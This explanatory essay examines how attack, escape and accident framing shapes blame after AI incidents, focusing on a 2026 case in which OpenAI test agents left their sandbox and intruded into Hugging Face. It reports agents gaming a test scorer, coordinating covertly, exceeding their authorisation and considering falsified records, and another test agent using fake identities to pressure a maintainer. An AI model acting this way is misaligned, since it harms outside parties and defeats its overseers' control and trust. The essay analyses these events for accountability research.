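# How war and escape metaphors shape public and policy responses to AI incidents

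## What it means to frame an AI incident as an attack, an escape or an accident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. Many of the incidents that drew attention in 2026 involved AI agents, programs in which an AI model chooses actions, such as running commands or sending messages, and carries them out through software tools. Journalists, companies, officials and lawyers often describe the same incident in competing ways, as they did after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Some call such an event an attack, an escape or an accident, while others attribute it to the company that ran the system.

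Calling an AI incident an attack, an escape or an accident suggests who did wrong and what governments should do. A frame describes an event by selecting a problem, a cause, someone to blame and a remedy. A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another, so that conclusions about the second carry over to the first.

The complaint that such wording misleads people is already common. In *‘Going rogue’*, a column for the business magazine Fortune, Ahmed (2026) objected that AI models now "escape" as if they were prisoners. He called this convenient for the companies that build them, because human responsibility seems to disappear if the public thinks the agents act on their own. The column followed tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press the project's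 maintainer to accept it. The institute used neither the rogue nor the prisoner metaphor in its account, but it wrote that "the agent engaged in social engineering". This is agentive language, which presents the AI as the doer of the action. Anthropomorphic language goes further and gives the AI human traits such as wishes or motives.

### The four jobs of a frame

Most work on the subject starts from *Framing* (1993), in which the communication scholar Entman defined framing as selecting "some aspects of a perceived reality" and making them more salient in a text, so that they are easier to notice, understand or remember. Framing an event typically involves defining a problem, naming its cause, passing a moral judgement and recommending a remedy. Entman's example is the "cold war" frame in American news. Reporters treated certain foreign civil wars as problems, identified communist rebels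 as the source, condemned atheistic aggression and commended US support for the other side. A single sentence can include several of these four elements, and a frame in a given text need not include all of them.

A frame can influence people as much through what it omits as through what it includes. Entman observed that before the Gulf War, American news offered two remedies for Iraq's aggression against Kuwait: war now, or sanctions now and war probably later. The frame excluded negotiation, so journalists did not treat it as news, few people came to support it, and politicians felt no pressure to consider it. Reporters can follow every rule of objectivity and still exclude an option this way, because a few scattered contrary facts do not give readers a rival account.

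Readers may not adopt the frame a text uses. Entman located frames in four places: the writer's mind, the text, the reader's mind and the surrounding culture. If a frame in the text matches nothing in the reader's mind, it may have little effect.

### One event under four frames

Suppose a hospital gives an AI agent access to its booking system and asks it to remove duplicate entries. Overnight the agent deletes the entire appointment list. Nobody told it to do that, and no outsider had a hand in it. A reporter with one sentence to spend could write any of these:

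- Attack frame: "An AI agent attacked a hospital overnight and destroyed its appointment list."
- Escape frame: "An AI agent went rogue overnight, broke free of its controls and wiped a hospital's appointment list."
- Accident frame: "A hospital lost its appointment list overnight in an accident involving an AI agent."
- Operator-failure frame: "A hospital let an AI agent delete records with no human check, and lost its appointment list overnight."

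| Frame | Who acts | Who gets the blame | What people fear | What remedy follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | The AI agent, as aggressor | The agent, or whoever seems to have sent it | The next attack | Defence or retaliation |
| Escape | The AI agent, as captive | The agent, and perhaps its keepers | An AI that nobody can stop | Stronger containment, or a kill switch (a power to shut the system down) |
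| Accident | Nobody in particular | Nobody, or somebody careless | A repeat of the same mishap | Repairs and safer procedures |
| Operator failure | The people who built, tested or ran the agent | Those same people | Other operators taking the same risk | Liability, audit and inspection |

The last column shows where choosing the wrong frame can waste money. A hospital that believes it was attacked might buy a better firewall, but that would not have helped here because the agent was already inside with valid permission to delete.

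The operator-failure sentence is also a frame, though it may look like a neutral account. It emphasises the missing human check and leaves out the agent's odd behaviour, which a software engineer would badly want to understand. Accounts of real cases differ in the same way. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist whom Ahmed quotes, said of agents in a case involving Anthropic that they were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". The AI Security Institute, writing about its own tests, reported autonomy and deception "without specific prompting". Someone who accepts only Seth's description will not look for misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended.

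Escape is the most metaphorical of the four frames. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, reviews the underlying theory of metaphor, which George Lakoff and Mark Johnson set out in 1980. Their standard example is argument as war, in which people shoot down a point, defend a position, and win or lose. Lakoff and Johnson call the inferences carried over from war to argument entailments. Applied to the hospital case, "escape" implies a captive who wants to get out, a wall, a guard and a public in danger outside. Thicker walls then seem the obvious answer. People overlook the questions of who set the task and who granted the permission, because an escaping prisoner is not carrying out a task the prison assigned. Policy scholars call a metaphor generative when it suggests solutions as well as describing the problem, as "cyberwar" did for computer security.

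Stone also complains, with reason, that scholars use "frame" in conflicting senses. In response, Stone sorted 685 metaphors from a research database, checked against 82 earlier studies, into 49 types for use in debates about AI policy.

The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* (2023), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, is the fullest survey of such comparisons in AI policy. Maas collected 55 analogies, from "black box" and "brain" to "weapon" and "product", and traced how analogies affect five stages: what engineers invent, what scholars study, which issues regulators take up, how policymakers frame them, and how legislatures and courts respond. Calling AI a product, for instance, suggests applying product-safety law, which can miss dangers that arise during development. Maas holds that a metaphor cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose, and recommends asking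 what each one hides and what alternatives the speaker had. This view suits incidents less well than it suits a whole technology, because "attack" and "escape" imply claims about a specific event, such as whether the agent had permission, that an investigator can check.

### Two meanings of "accident"

People use "accident" to mean either that nobody intended the harm or that nobody was at fault. Only the second meaning excuses the operator. The hospital's loss was an accident in the first sense, but calling it one doesn't settle whether anybody was at fault. That depends on facts such as whether staff tested the agent on a copy of the data or left a warning unread.

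Writers on road safety have disagreed for years about whether to call crashes accidents. In 2016 the Associated Press told its journalists to avoid "accident" for car crashes where somebody claims or proves negligence, because some readers take the word to exonerate the person responsible. Merriam-Webster did not adopt this rule, pointing out in *What is an accident* that its legal dictionary allows for accidents that happen through carelessness. The Colorado Department of Transportation's guide to writing about crashes, *Your words matter*, sides with the Associated Press because "accident" suggests that nobody was at fault and the crash was inevitable. The guide also advises writers to say that a driver, rather than a car, hit somebody, since naming the car neutralises blame. The sentence "an AI agent deleted the list" similarly names the machine rather than a person, though an agent chooses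 its actions in a way that a car does not.

In writing about AI risk, "accident" formally has the narrower meaning. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, describes accident risks as coming from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, and misuse risks as coming from people who use AI for malicious ends. In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) describes a common way of sorting bad outcomes by who wanted them. An outcome counts as misuse if the people involved wanted it, misalignment if the AI did, and an accident if nobody in power did. Grace doubts that real scenarios fit these categories so neatly.

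Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argued that calling a disaster an accident absolves the people who built and released the technology, when "they should have known better". Two AI safety researchers, Rohin Shah and Steven Byrnes, disagreed in the replies. Shah noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Byrnes pointed out that the presidential commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had "accident" in its title and assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes added that when a child breaks a vase and says it was an accident, the parent answers "you should have been more careful", which blames the child without denying that it was an accident.

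Shah and Byrnes are right about what "accident" can mean, but Krueger's point is about how most people understand the word, which a few examples cannot settle. The law already has terms for harm that is neither malicious nor simply bad luck. A reckless person knew of the danger and went ahead, while a negligent person ought to have known of it. A writer who has the facts can use those terms. Otherwise, the writer can say that nobody appears to have intended the harm and that the question of fault is open.

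### Words that engineers mean literally

"Attack", "sandbox escape" and "jailbreak" are ordinary terms in computer security, so an engineer who uses one in a report may not intend to frame the incident in any particular way.

Specialists define "attack" in several ways. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives four definitions. Under the first, the activity must be malicious. Another covers any attempt to gain unauthorised access to a system, whatever the motive, and a third covers any realised threat that affects, among other things, the availability of a computing resource. The loss of the hospital's list doesn't meet the first definition, because nobody meant harm, or the second, because the agent had legitimate access, but it arguably meets the third. In *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security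 Agency (CISA) defines an attack as an attempt at unauthorised access and an attacker as a party who acts with malicious intent. Under these definitions, there could be an attack without an attacker. An AI agent that tries to enter a forbidden system to finish its assigned task might be an example, but a newspaper reader who sees "attack" will probably assume that someone acted maliciously.

A sandbox is a restricted computing environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. The example in NIST's *Sandbox* entry is a Java applet, a small program inside a web page that normally cannot access the user's files or network. When code gets past those limits, engineers call it a sandbox escape, although an applet has no intentions. Either someone wrote code to exploit a flaw in the barrier, or the barrier had a gap and the program ran through it.

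Security specialists use "jailbreak" for a prompt that a person writes to get an AI model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. A security researcher quoted by SecurityWeek mentions the "DAN (Do Anything Now) jailbreak" in passing, as a known example among other attacks on AI systems. But a reader who sees "AI jailbreak" in a headline could easily imagine that the AI itself had broken out.

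A company's use of the word "escape" in a technical report is weak evidence that it wanted to portray the incident as a prison break, though readers may still see it that way.

### How a survey experiment isolates wording

Whether such words change anyone's opinion is a question for survey experiments, in which researchers give randomly chosen groups different texts and compare their answers. Suppose half the readers learn that the hospital's agent "went rogue" and half that it "malfunctioned", and all of them then rate how much blame the hospital deserves. Write Z = 1 for the first wording, Z = 0 for the second, and Y for a reader's rating. The average effect of the wording is

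E[Y(Z = 1) − Y(Z = 0)],

the mean gap between the rating each reader would give after one version and after the other. No reader sees both. But because chance alone decides who reads which, the groups should not differ systematically in politics, age or fondness for robot films, and the difference between their average ratings is an unbiased estimate of the effect.

Comparing two versions of a text tests the effect of wording only if both state the same facts. The classic example comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the safe programme was described as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it. When the description said instead that 400 would die, 22 percent did. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016), in *The End of Framing as we Know it*, call this equivalence framing and contrast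 it with emphasis framing, in which the versions contain different facts or arguments. An emphasis experiment can show that one message persuades better than another, but not that the wording is the reason, since that message may contain the better argument.

The four hospital sentences would therefore make a poor experiment. Only one mentions the missing human check, so if its readers blamed the hospital more, that fact might explain the difference just as well as the frame would. A better experiment would give all readers the same paragraph except for one verb. A researcher who also wants to measure the effect of mentioning the missing check needs four versions, with and without that fact for each of two verbs.

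Cacciatore and colleagues reject Entman's definition as "too loose to have practical value" and argue that it has made framing effects look more widespread and powerful than they are. They have a strong case when the definition is used to make claims about cause, but the loose definition still works better for sorting what newspapers, companies and politicians said about an incident, because real accounts differ in their facts as well as their words.

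Even when two descriptions state the same facts, readers may infer different things from them. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) showed that readers who learn that a country is "a democracy" also change their guesses about other things, such as its location. In the same way, "went rogue" might lead readers to assume that the agent was unusually powerful, or that patients came to harm. A researcher measuring a headline's overall effect on readers can count such guesses as part of that effect. But a researcher testing whether belief in a wilful machine shifts blame away from the hospital cannot, because the other guesses may also affect whom readers blame. For that test, background beliefs, B, must be the same under both wordings: B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0).

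Researchers can check this by asking readers about those background beliefs directly. Preventing the problem is harder. Dafoe and colleagues found that telling people to consider a scenario in the abstract did not help. Spelling out background details evened out beliefs about those details and closely related ones, but not about the rest. Constructing a scenario in which chance decides the factor of interest tended to reduce the imbalance across all of these beliefs, though it raised other difficulties. Only 14 percent of the published scenario-based survey experiments they reviewed showed any awareness of the problem.

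## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and the competing accounts of it

In a survey experiment, researchers can hold the facts fixed while changing the wording, but they can't do this in a real incident. For months after AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, new facts and new descriptions emerged together, and some early descriptions relied on details that turned out to be wrong.

### The events

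OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can attack software. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software through a package service inside OpenAI's network. They found ways to misuse that service, first to leave messages for one another and then to reach the internet.

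Two models were involved. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork, did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, had a smaller role. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. The runs continue. |
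| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to ExploitGym agents and advise that the run need not stop. |
| 5–7 July | The package service has crashed, and staff find that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI pauses tests, rebuilds the service and restarts on 7 July. |
| 10–13 July | Agents find exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, break into its systems and spread through them until Hugging Face shuts them out. |
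| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unknown party and says it has told law enforcement. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it connects its own agents with the intrusion. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part. |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down the last known running version of the research model's family. |

Sixty-four days passed between the first sign and the last shutdown. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. The harm was limited. Agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, along with credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

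*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) provides the best evidence on the agents themselves. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and written reasoning. OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

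The agents apparently broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how ExploitGym's scorer worked, so that they could fool it. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents stuck on such tasks started looking for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flag. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in their flags.

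This corrects the first news reports. Fortune (2026) wrote on 22 July that the AI intended to steal the test answers, and Booth (2026) wrote in TIME's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the stolen information helped the models score higher. OpenAI had also said in July that the agents were looking for solutions, but by late August it acknowledged that the agents had gained nothing on the test.

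Wijk and colleagues' investigation had limits that matter for the later arguments. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They had far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse it. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded assessing how well its safeguards worked. Their report is strong evidence about what the agents did, but it provides no evidence either way about whether OpenAI ran the test competently.

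### From "attacker" to "civilization"

The first public account, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), used the attack frame. It described a "campaign" by an "attacker" and an "adversary", "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company did not know "which model powered the attacker's agents", a phrase implying that someone had sent them. Headlines on 20 July already left that person out. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) and Paganini's *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers* (2026) both presented AI agents as the main actors.

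A day later, the companies' accounts no longer described a hostile attacker. The title of OpenAI's notice, "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation" (OpenAI, 2026), made the event sound like routine cooperation, though the text called it "an unprecedented cyber incident". The notice described OpenAI's models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution". Hugging Face had gone to the police the week before, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, now said that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

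The next version, and the one most people remember, is that the AI escaped. OpenAI's notice contains neither "escape" nor "rogue". It says that the models spent a lot of computing power "finding a way to obtain open Internet access", which presents them as agents but hardly describes a prison break. Journalists added that imagery. Fortune wrote that the models "escaped a controlled testing environment", CNBC that they "broke out", and Booth that they "broke containment", though his headline said OpenAI had lost control. "Escape" was a reasonable summary, since engineers themselves use the term "sandbox escape". But newsrooms were partly responsible for the rogue-robot story that some critics blame on OpenAI's press office.

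By contrast, Hugging Face titled its detailed timeline of 28 July "Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion", which identifies the kind of company the agents came from. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) linked to the timeline and called the incident "OpenAI's recent accidental cyberattack". That phrase fits the facts rather well, though it sounds contradictory. The access was unauthorised, nobody at OpenAI intended it, and the phrase names the company whose agents gained it.

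On 26 August OpenAI replaced the language of security with that of AI safety research. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it described the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", called the agents a "swarm", and wrote that an "ecosystem of misalignment" had grown up on their message board. The four causes it named are all model behaviours: cheating for reward, persistence at impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. Human decisions appear elsewhere in the post, where OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July crash did not know what a team had seen in May, and that it is still reviewing how this happened.

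The technical report also blamed "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", the most forgiving version of the accident frame. "Rare" is hard to accept. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, so impossible tasks were a permanent part of it, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents had also been improvising message boards since May. Yet OpenAI published the embarrassing dates, and nearly every critic who accuses it of ignoring warnings relies on them.

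News outlets could draw either story from the same documents. Constantin (2026) emphasized the company's failure in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI wrote more mildly in the report that, with hindsight, early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

The most elaborate metaphor appeared three days later in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, where the podcaster Patel (2026) described "three consecutive secret AI civilizations", each rising from the ruins of the last. He compared one agent to Philip of Macedon and its successor to Alexander the Great, and described the humans as unaware of "the conspiracy". Patel wanted to make two long reports readable, and he succeeded. He also said plainly that AI training is sloppy and that OpenAI seemed to have been lazy about its scorer. But telling the story as a history of civilizations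 makes the company that built the agents, set their tasks and restarted the test seem like part of the background.

The evidence that the agents formed a civilization is mixed. Some agents assigned work to others, and they developed conventions such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other. They called themselves a "collective" and a "swarm" before Patel or OpenAI did. But Wijk and colleagues found that coordination sometimes broke down into conflict, and OpenAI quoted an agent complaining that others had ignored its requests to pause. The investigators also warned that GPT-5.6 Sol, which summarised the transcripts and chose many of the anecdotes, may have tended to "exaggerate the impressiveness and coordination of agent activities".

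### "Warning shot"

In the military sense, a warning shot is one that somebody fires to miss on purpose, so that the other side knows what will follow if it doesn't stop. The Hugging Face intrusion doesn't fit this definition, because nobody was sending humanity a message and the agents did break into Hugging Face. They were trying to fool a test scorer.

People who work on AI safety use the phrase more loosely, for an incident alarming enough to change behaviour but mild enough to leave time for that change. Perrigo (2026) used it this way in the TIME article *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, to describe "a rogue AI escaping its testing environment and causing real-world damage". The phrase fairly describes the intrusion in that sense, because the damage was small and, as Booth pointed out, agents with the same abilities could have done far worse in a hospital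 or a power grid.

Fortune's headline paired "rogue" with "warning shot" the day after OpenAI's disclosure, five weeks before OpenAI adopted the phrase. OpenAI put it in quotation marks and defined it as evidence that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can now get round technical controls and "take dangerous actions that no human directed". It called the incident a warning shot "for us and for the world". The headline of Muncaster's *OpenAI* (2026), a report for the trade magazine Infosecurity, shortened this to a "Warning Shot" to "the World". This left out "for us", the only hint that OpenAI was among those who needed warning. A few days later, Patel interviewed one of the METR investigators. The line at the top of the interview, *Ajeya Cotra* (2026), was that this "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get".

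Calling the intrusion a "warning shot" overlooks the warnings OpenAI had already had: the agent that its own team watched in May, the alert on 27 June and the crash on 4 July. The intrusion may have been a warning to the public, but for OpenAI it was what those earlier events had warned of. An OpenAI employee also told Booth that outsiders saw a warning shot, while people inside the company had been dealing with similar incidents for some time.

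Other signs had passed without anyone calling them warning shots. The essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists evidence from April onwards that models could hack, break confinement and act without human initiative. News of JadePuffer, a ransomware operation, came out on 1 July. The security company Sysdig thought it might be the first documented attack that agents carried out from start to finish, but most people in AI policy missed it. An incident becomes a warning shot when enough people treat it as one, which is much more likely when the victim and the culprit are famous.

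### Impressive models, dangerous models or a careless company

A week after the disclosure, Klonick (2026), a law professor at St. John's University, sorted the reactions by how people explained the incident. The article, *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, appeared in Lawfare, a site on law and national security.

The admirers attributed the intrusion to how good OpenAI's models are. Klonick's example is Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, who thanked OpenAI's team and found it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously". People worried about human extinction gave the same explanation but drew the opposite conclusion. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against such risks, compared frontier models to biological weapons and renewed his call for an international ban on superintelligent AI. Klonick also puts Sean Cassidy, the security chief of the financial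 technology company Plaid, in this group for calling it "the most important day in information security". That seems a stretch, because someone could believe that without having any view on extinction.

Many computer security specialists instead said that OpenAI was bad at its job. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called the incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Jake Williams of IANS Research observed that when one person says the model escaped the sandbox, another hears an admission that you built the sandbox wrong. Klonick agrees with them and argues that the other two stories lead governments to the wrong remedies.

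The sorting is useful because it shows that admirers and alarmists agree about the cause. It is less useful for choosing between explanations, because better models make a given sandbox less safe, so very capable models and inadequate containment can both be part of the same explanation. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work at Meta, said that companies had run this kind of test for years and that what had changed was the power of the models. He also thought that OpenAI should probably have cut the test environment off from the outside world altogether.

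Klonick ends by saying that the models escaped "because someone left the door open". Later reports support this only in part. The agents got through by finding a previously unknown flaw in the package service, which is more like picking a lock than walking through an open door. But OpenAI knew by 5 July that agents had already taken over that service once. It repaired the weaknesses it had found and chose to keep relying on the service. After it restarted the tests, the agents were on the internet again within about a day.

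### The marketing charge

Klonick also argues that OpenAI described a control failure in a tone of awe, so that "the apology doubles as an advertisement". She borrows the term "criti-hype" from the historian of technology Lee Vinsel, who uses it for criticism that takes an industry's grandest claims at face value and so advertises its power. Her evidence includes OpenAI's offer to bring Hugging Face into its special-access programme for cyber-capable models, which made the company a customer for the product that had attacked it.

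Security professionals were harsher about the notice. Marcus Hutchins, quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, called it "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Heather Ceylan, security chief at the software company Box, thought the spin was "a little too clean" because both companies came out looking good.

On social media this became a claim that the whole incident was a stunt. Casey Newton, a technology journalist whose fiancé works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, called that ridiculous in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. He wrote that OpenAI had lost control of its models, that the models had hacked one of its partners, that OpenAI had failed to notice for days, and that the police were involved. In Germany, Weiß (2026) was amazed in *Natürlich war es kein PR-Stunt* ("Of course it was not a PR stunt") that anyone had to say so. He quoted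 Rob Miles, who makes videos on AI safety, as saying that some people become "staggeringly credulous" when a story sounds cynical enough.

Newton and Weiß are right that the intrusion wasn't a publicity stunt. Hugging Face reported a crime before either company knew whose agents were responsible, and an anonymous crime would be a poor way to start a publicity campaign. But Klonick never claimed it was a stunt, and says so. She criticizes how OpenAI used an event it hadn't wanted. Newton concedes that this is a "slightly stronger version" of the argument, but replies that any benefit to OpenAI can hardly outweigh having a model that it can't control and that might attack other companies. This shows why OpenAI wouldn't have welcomed the intrusion, but OpenAI may still have described it afterward in the most flattering way available.

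The July notice supports Klonick on that point. It included a chart of how capable recent models had become at long cyber operations, and in it the company invited other defenders to apply for access. It also stated, less prominently, that the company had reduced its models' refusals and left some safeguards off. The August documents fit her description less well. They describe missed signals in detail and report setbacks that the company would not have chosen for marketing, such as locking away the research model and delaying the training of new ones.

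### Whether the agents "went rogue"

By the time Klonick wrote, "rogue" was widely used, and a number of experts had objected to it, though not all for the same reason.

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, objected to the suggestion that the agent had rebelled. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker. "It's not gone rogue." He thought it had simply cheated. Scientific American published his comments under a page title, visible in link previews, that began "What OpenAI's rogue agent really did". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called the idea of a rogue agent "a convenient framing" that credits the models with autonomy or intent they lack, excuses OpenAI and makes its products look unstoppable, "when they just didn't do the basics". Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher in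 Bavaria, took the companies to be saying that "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model". The neuroscientist Anil Seth wrote, in a post that Ahmed quotes, that words such as "going rogue" make the challenge of controlling AI "much harder than it already is".

In November, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) extended the complaint to the words "misaligned" and "autonomous" in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. Official inquiries were under way, and they feared that investigators who began with the model's behaviour would end up building the company's defence. They wrote that what models do is simply the result of human processes and decisions.

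Newton replied that AI companies are responsible for what their models do, even though they do not fully control them. He had once seen the value of resisting human-sounding language, because such language can absolve the people who build these systems, but he thought that arguments over definitions had become a way to avoid thinking about the danger. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gave Stokel-Walker a narrower defence of the word "rogue", saying that the agent did something its makers clearly hadn't intended but had no malicious goal of its own.

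Woodward is right that there was no rebellion. Wijk and colleagues found agents preoccupied with passing a test, and in every case they saw, the agents that considered falsifying their records wanted to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. But "it was asked to do something, and it did it" misdescribes the instructions. OpenAI had told the agents to hack an assigned program through one specified flaw, and had told them that other methods would fail. Many of them understood this. One wrote in its reasoning about Hugging Face, "This is arguably unauthorized," then continued, "Yet goal solution." Another stopped because its instructions did not cover outside companies, but resumed after a fellow agent, not a person, posted GO on the message board and set a six-minute deadline.

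Khlaaf's charge that OpenAI skipped the basics also has good support, some of it from OpenAI. The company later repeated the test with the standing instructions and software that its customers get, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also calculated that its current system for monitoring the agents' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Stokel-Walker that the setup looked neither well sandboxed nor well monitored. Staff let the run continue after the alert in June, and OpenAI restarted the tests in July. Months earlier, two employees had written to top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the new models during testing, the New York Times reported in September. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as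 possible.

Nguyen and colleagues arrange most of these dates into a damning timeline, but they mistakenly place the 1,200 agents and their 70,000 messages under the June alert. Wijk and colleagues counted them after the July restart. The correction makes the June decision look a little better and the July decision worse.

Their claim that "there is no evidence to suggest that these agents could not be controlled" is stronger than the facts support. OpenAI tried to control the agents on 5 and 6 July, and failed. It could have switched them off, as it did at the end of July, but a company has to know that something is wrong before it can decide to do that. The agents' behaviour is also worth studying even though people caused it. OpenAI found that during training, one agent had broken into the place where the correct answer was stored, copied it and received a reward, and that this kind of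 cheating grew more common as training went on. OpenAI had unintentionally taught its agents to cheat, and had not noticed. That was the operator's failure, and finding and preventing another like it requires studying the model.

Newton's position holds up best, and people who disagree about the word "rogue" often agree with it in substance. Hobbhahn, who was willing to use the word, also said of OpenAI: "You're building the AI. You have to be able to contain it." The New York Times used the word and pointed to OpenAI's responsibility in the same opening sentence, which Marcus (2026) reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*: "Months before OpenAI's artificial intelligence went rogue, two employees raised an alarm". Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a persistent critic of the industry, put "so-called" in front of "rogue agents" and predicted that the article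 would be the first exhibit in any lawsuit. Despite the objections, the word was still in a headline in October, when Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*, reported that more cases were coming.

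## Whether wording moves blame from companies to machines

Critics of the phrase "went rogue" predict that readers will blame the model more and the company less when an incident is described as something the model did. A few psychologists have tested this, but their evidence is more limited than the critics' confidence suggests.

The proposed mechanism starts with the choice of grammatical subject. In "the boy broke the window", readers take the boy, the subject of an active verb, to be the cause of the damage. "The window broke" describes the same event without mentioning him. Petersen and Almor (2025) explain in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* that linguists have long associated the subject position with will, awareness and causal power. In English, the subject can also be a thing. In one of their invented examples, a product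 called Scan AI "saved many lives", so the subject is the product rather than the doctors who used it. Earlier experiments found that making radon gas or obesity the subject led people to assign it more responsibility.

That would explain why a machine gets more blame, but not why a company gets less. The company would get less only if people divided a fixed amount of blame between the two. A reader could just as well decide that the model behaved badly and that the company was reckless to run it.

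### The candle experiment

In *How much for a transitive?* (Fausey and Boroditsky, 2010), 236 Stanford students read about Mrs Smith, who accidentally starts a restaurant fire. In one version, "she toppled the candle and ignited the whole tablecloth". In the other, "the candle toppled and the whole tablecloth ignited". Both versions use the same nouns, verbs and adjectives. On a scale from 1 to 7, students who read the first version rated her blame at 4.83 on average, compared with 4.01 for the second. They also wanted her to pay more of the $1,500 damage, $935 rather than $689. Both differences are about half a standard deviation.

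In a second study, students learned that an independent panel had already rated Mrs Smith's blame as low, middling or high. The first version still led to a fine that was $153 higher on average, so the wording affected the fine even when students had been told how much she was to blame.

The third study used a real event, the 2004 Super Bowl show in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. Participants divided the blame among Timberlake, Jackson and chance. Timberlake got 39 percent from those who read that he "tore part of the bodice" and 30 percent from those who read that "part of the bodice tore". Watching the video did not change this gap. Under the second wording, the blame taken off Timberlake went to chance, and Jackson's share stayed the same. If AI incidents work the same way, a company may benefit most from wording that names no culprit, such as "the records disappeared",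 rather than wording that blames the model.

The original finding has held up in English. Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated the first two studies with a large American sample and got the same results. A conference poster, *'he Ignited the Napkin' Versus 'the Napkin Ignited'* (Sudo, Durant and colleagues, 2019), also reported effects on blame and money. But Tonković and colleagues found a smaller effect on blame and none on the fine when they tested Croatian students.

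Posavec (2023) then tested 13 accident stories on 462 people in Croatia, in a master's thesis titled *Uloga lingvističke agentivnosti u pripisivanju krivnje nakon slučajnih događaja* ("The role of linguistic agentivity in the attribution of blame after accidental events"). The wording changed blame in four of the stories and punishment in none. Perhaps Croatian verbs work differently, or perhaps the restaurant fire story is unusually likely to produce the effect. Posavec's results don't show which explanation is right, but they are a reason not to assume that wording will affect blame for OpenAI as it did for Mrs Smith.

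Outside the laboratory, cause and effect are harder to tell apart. Fausey and Boroditsky examined records from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Cases with the phrase "burned it" ended in a guilty verdict 77 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for cases with "it burned". They acknowledge that the wording may not have swayed anyone, because people may use stronger wording about guiltier defendants.

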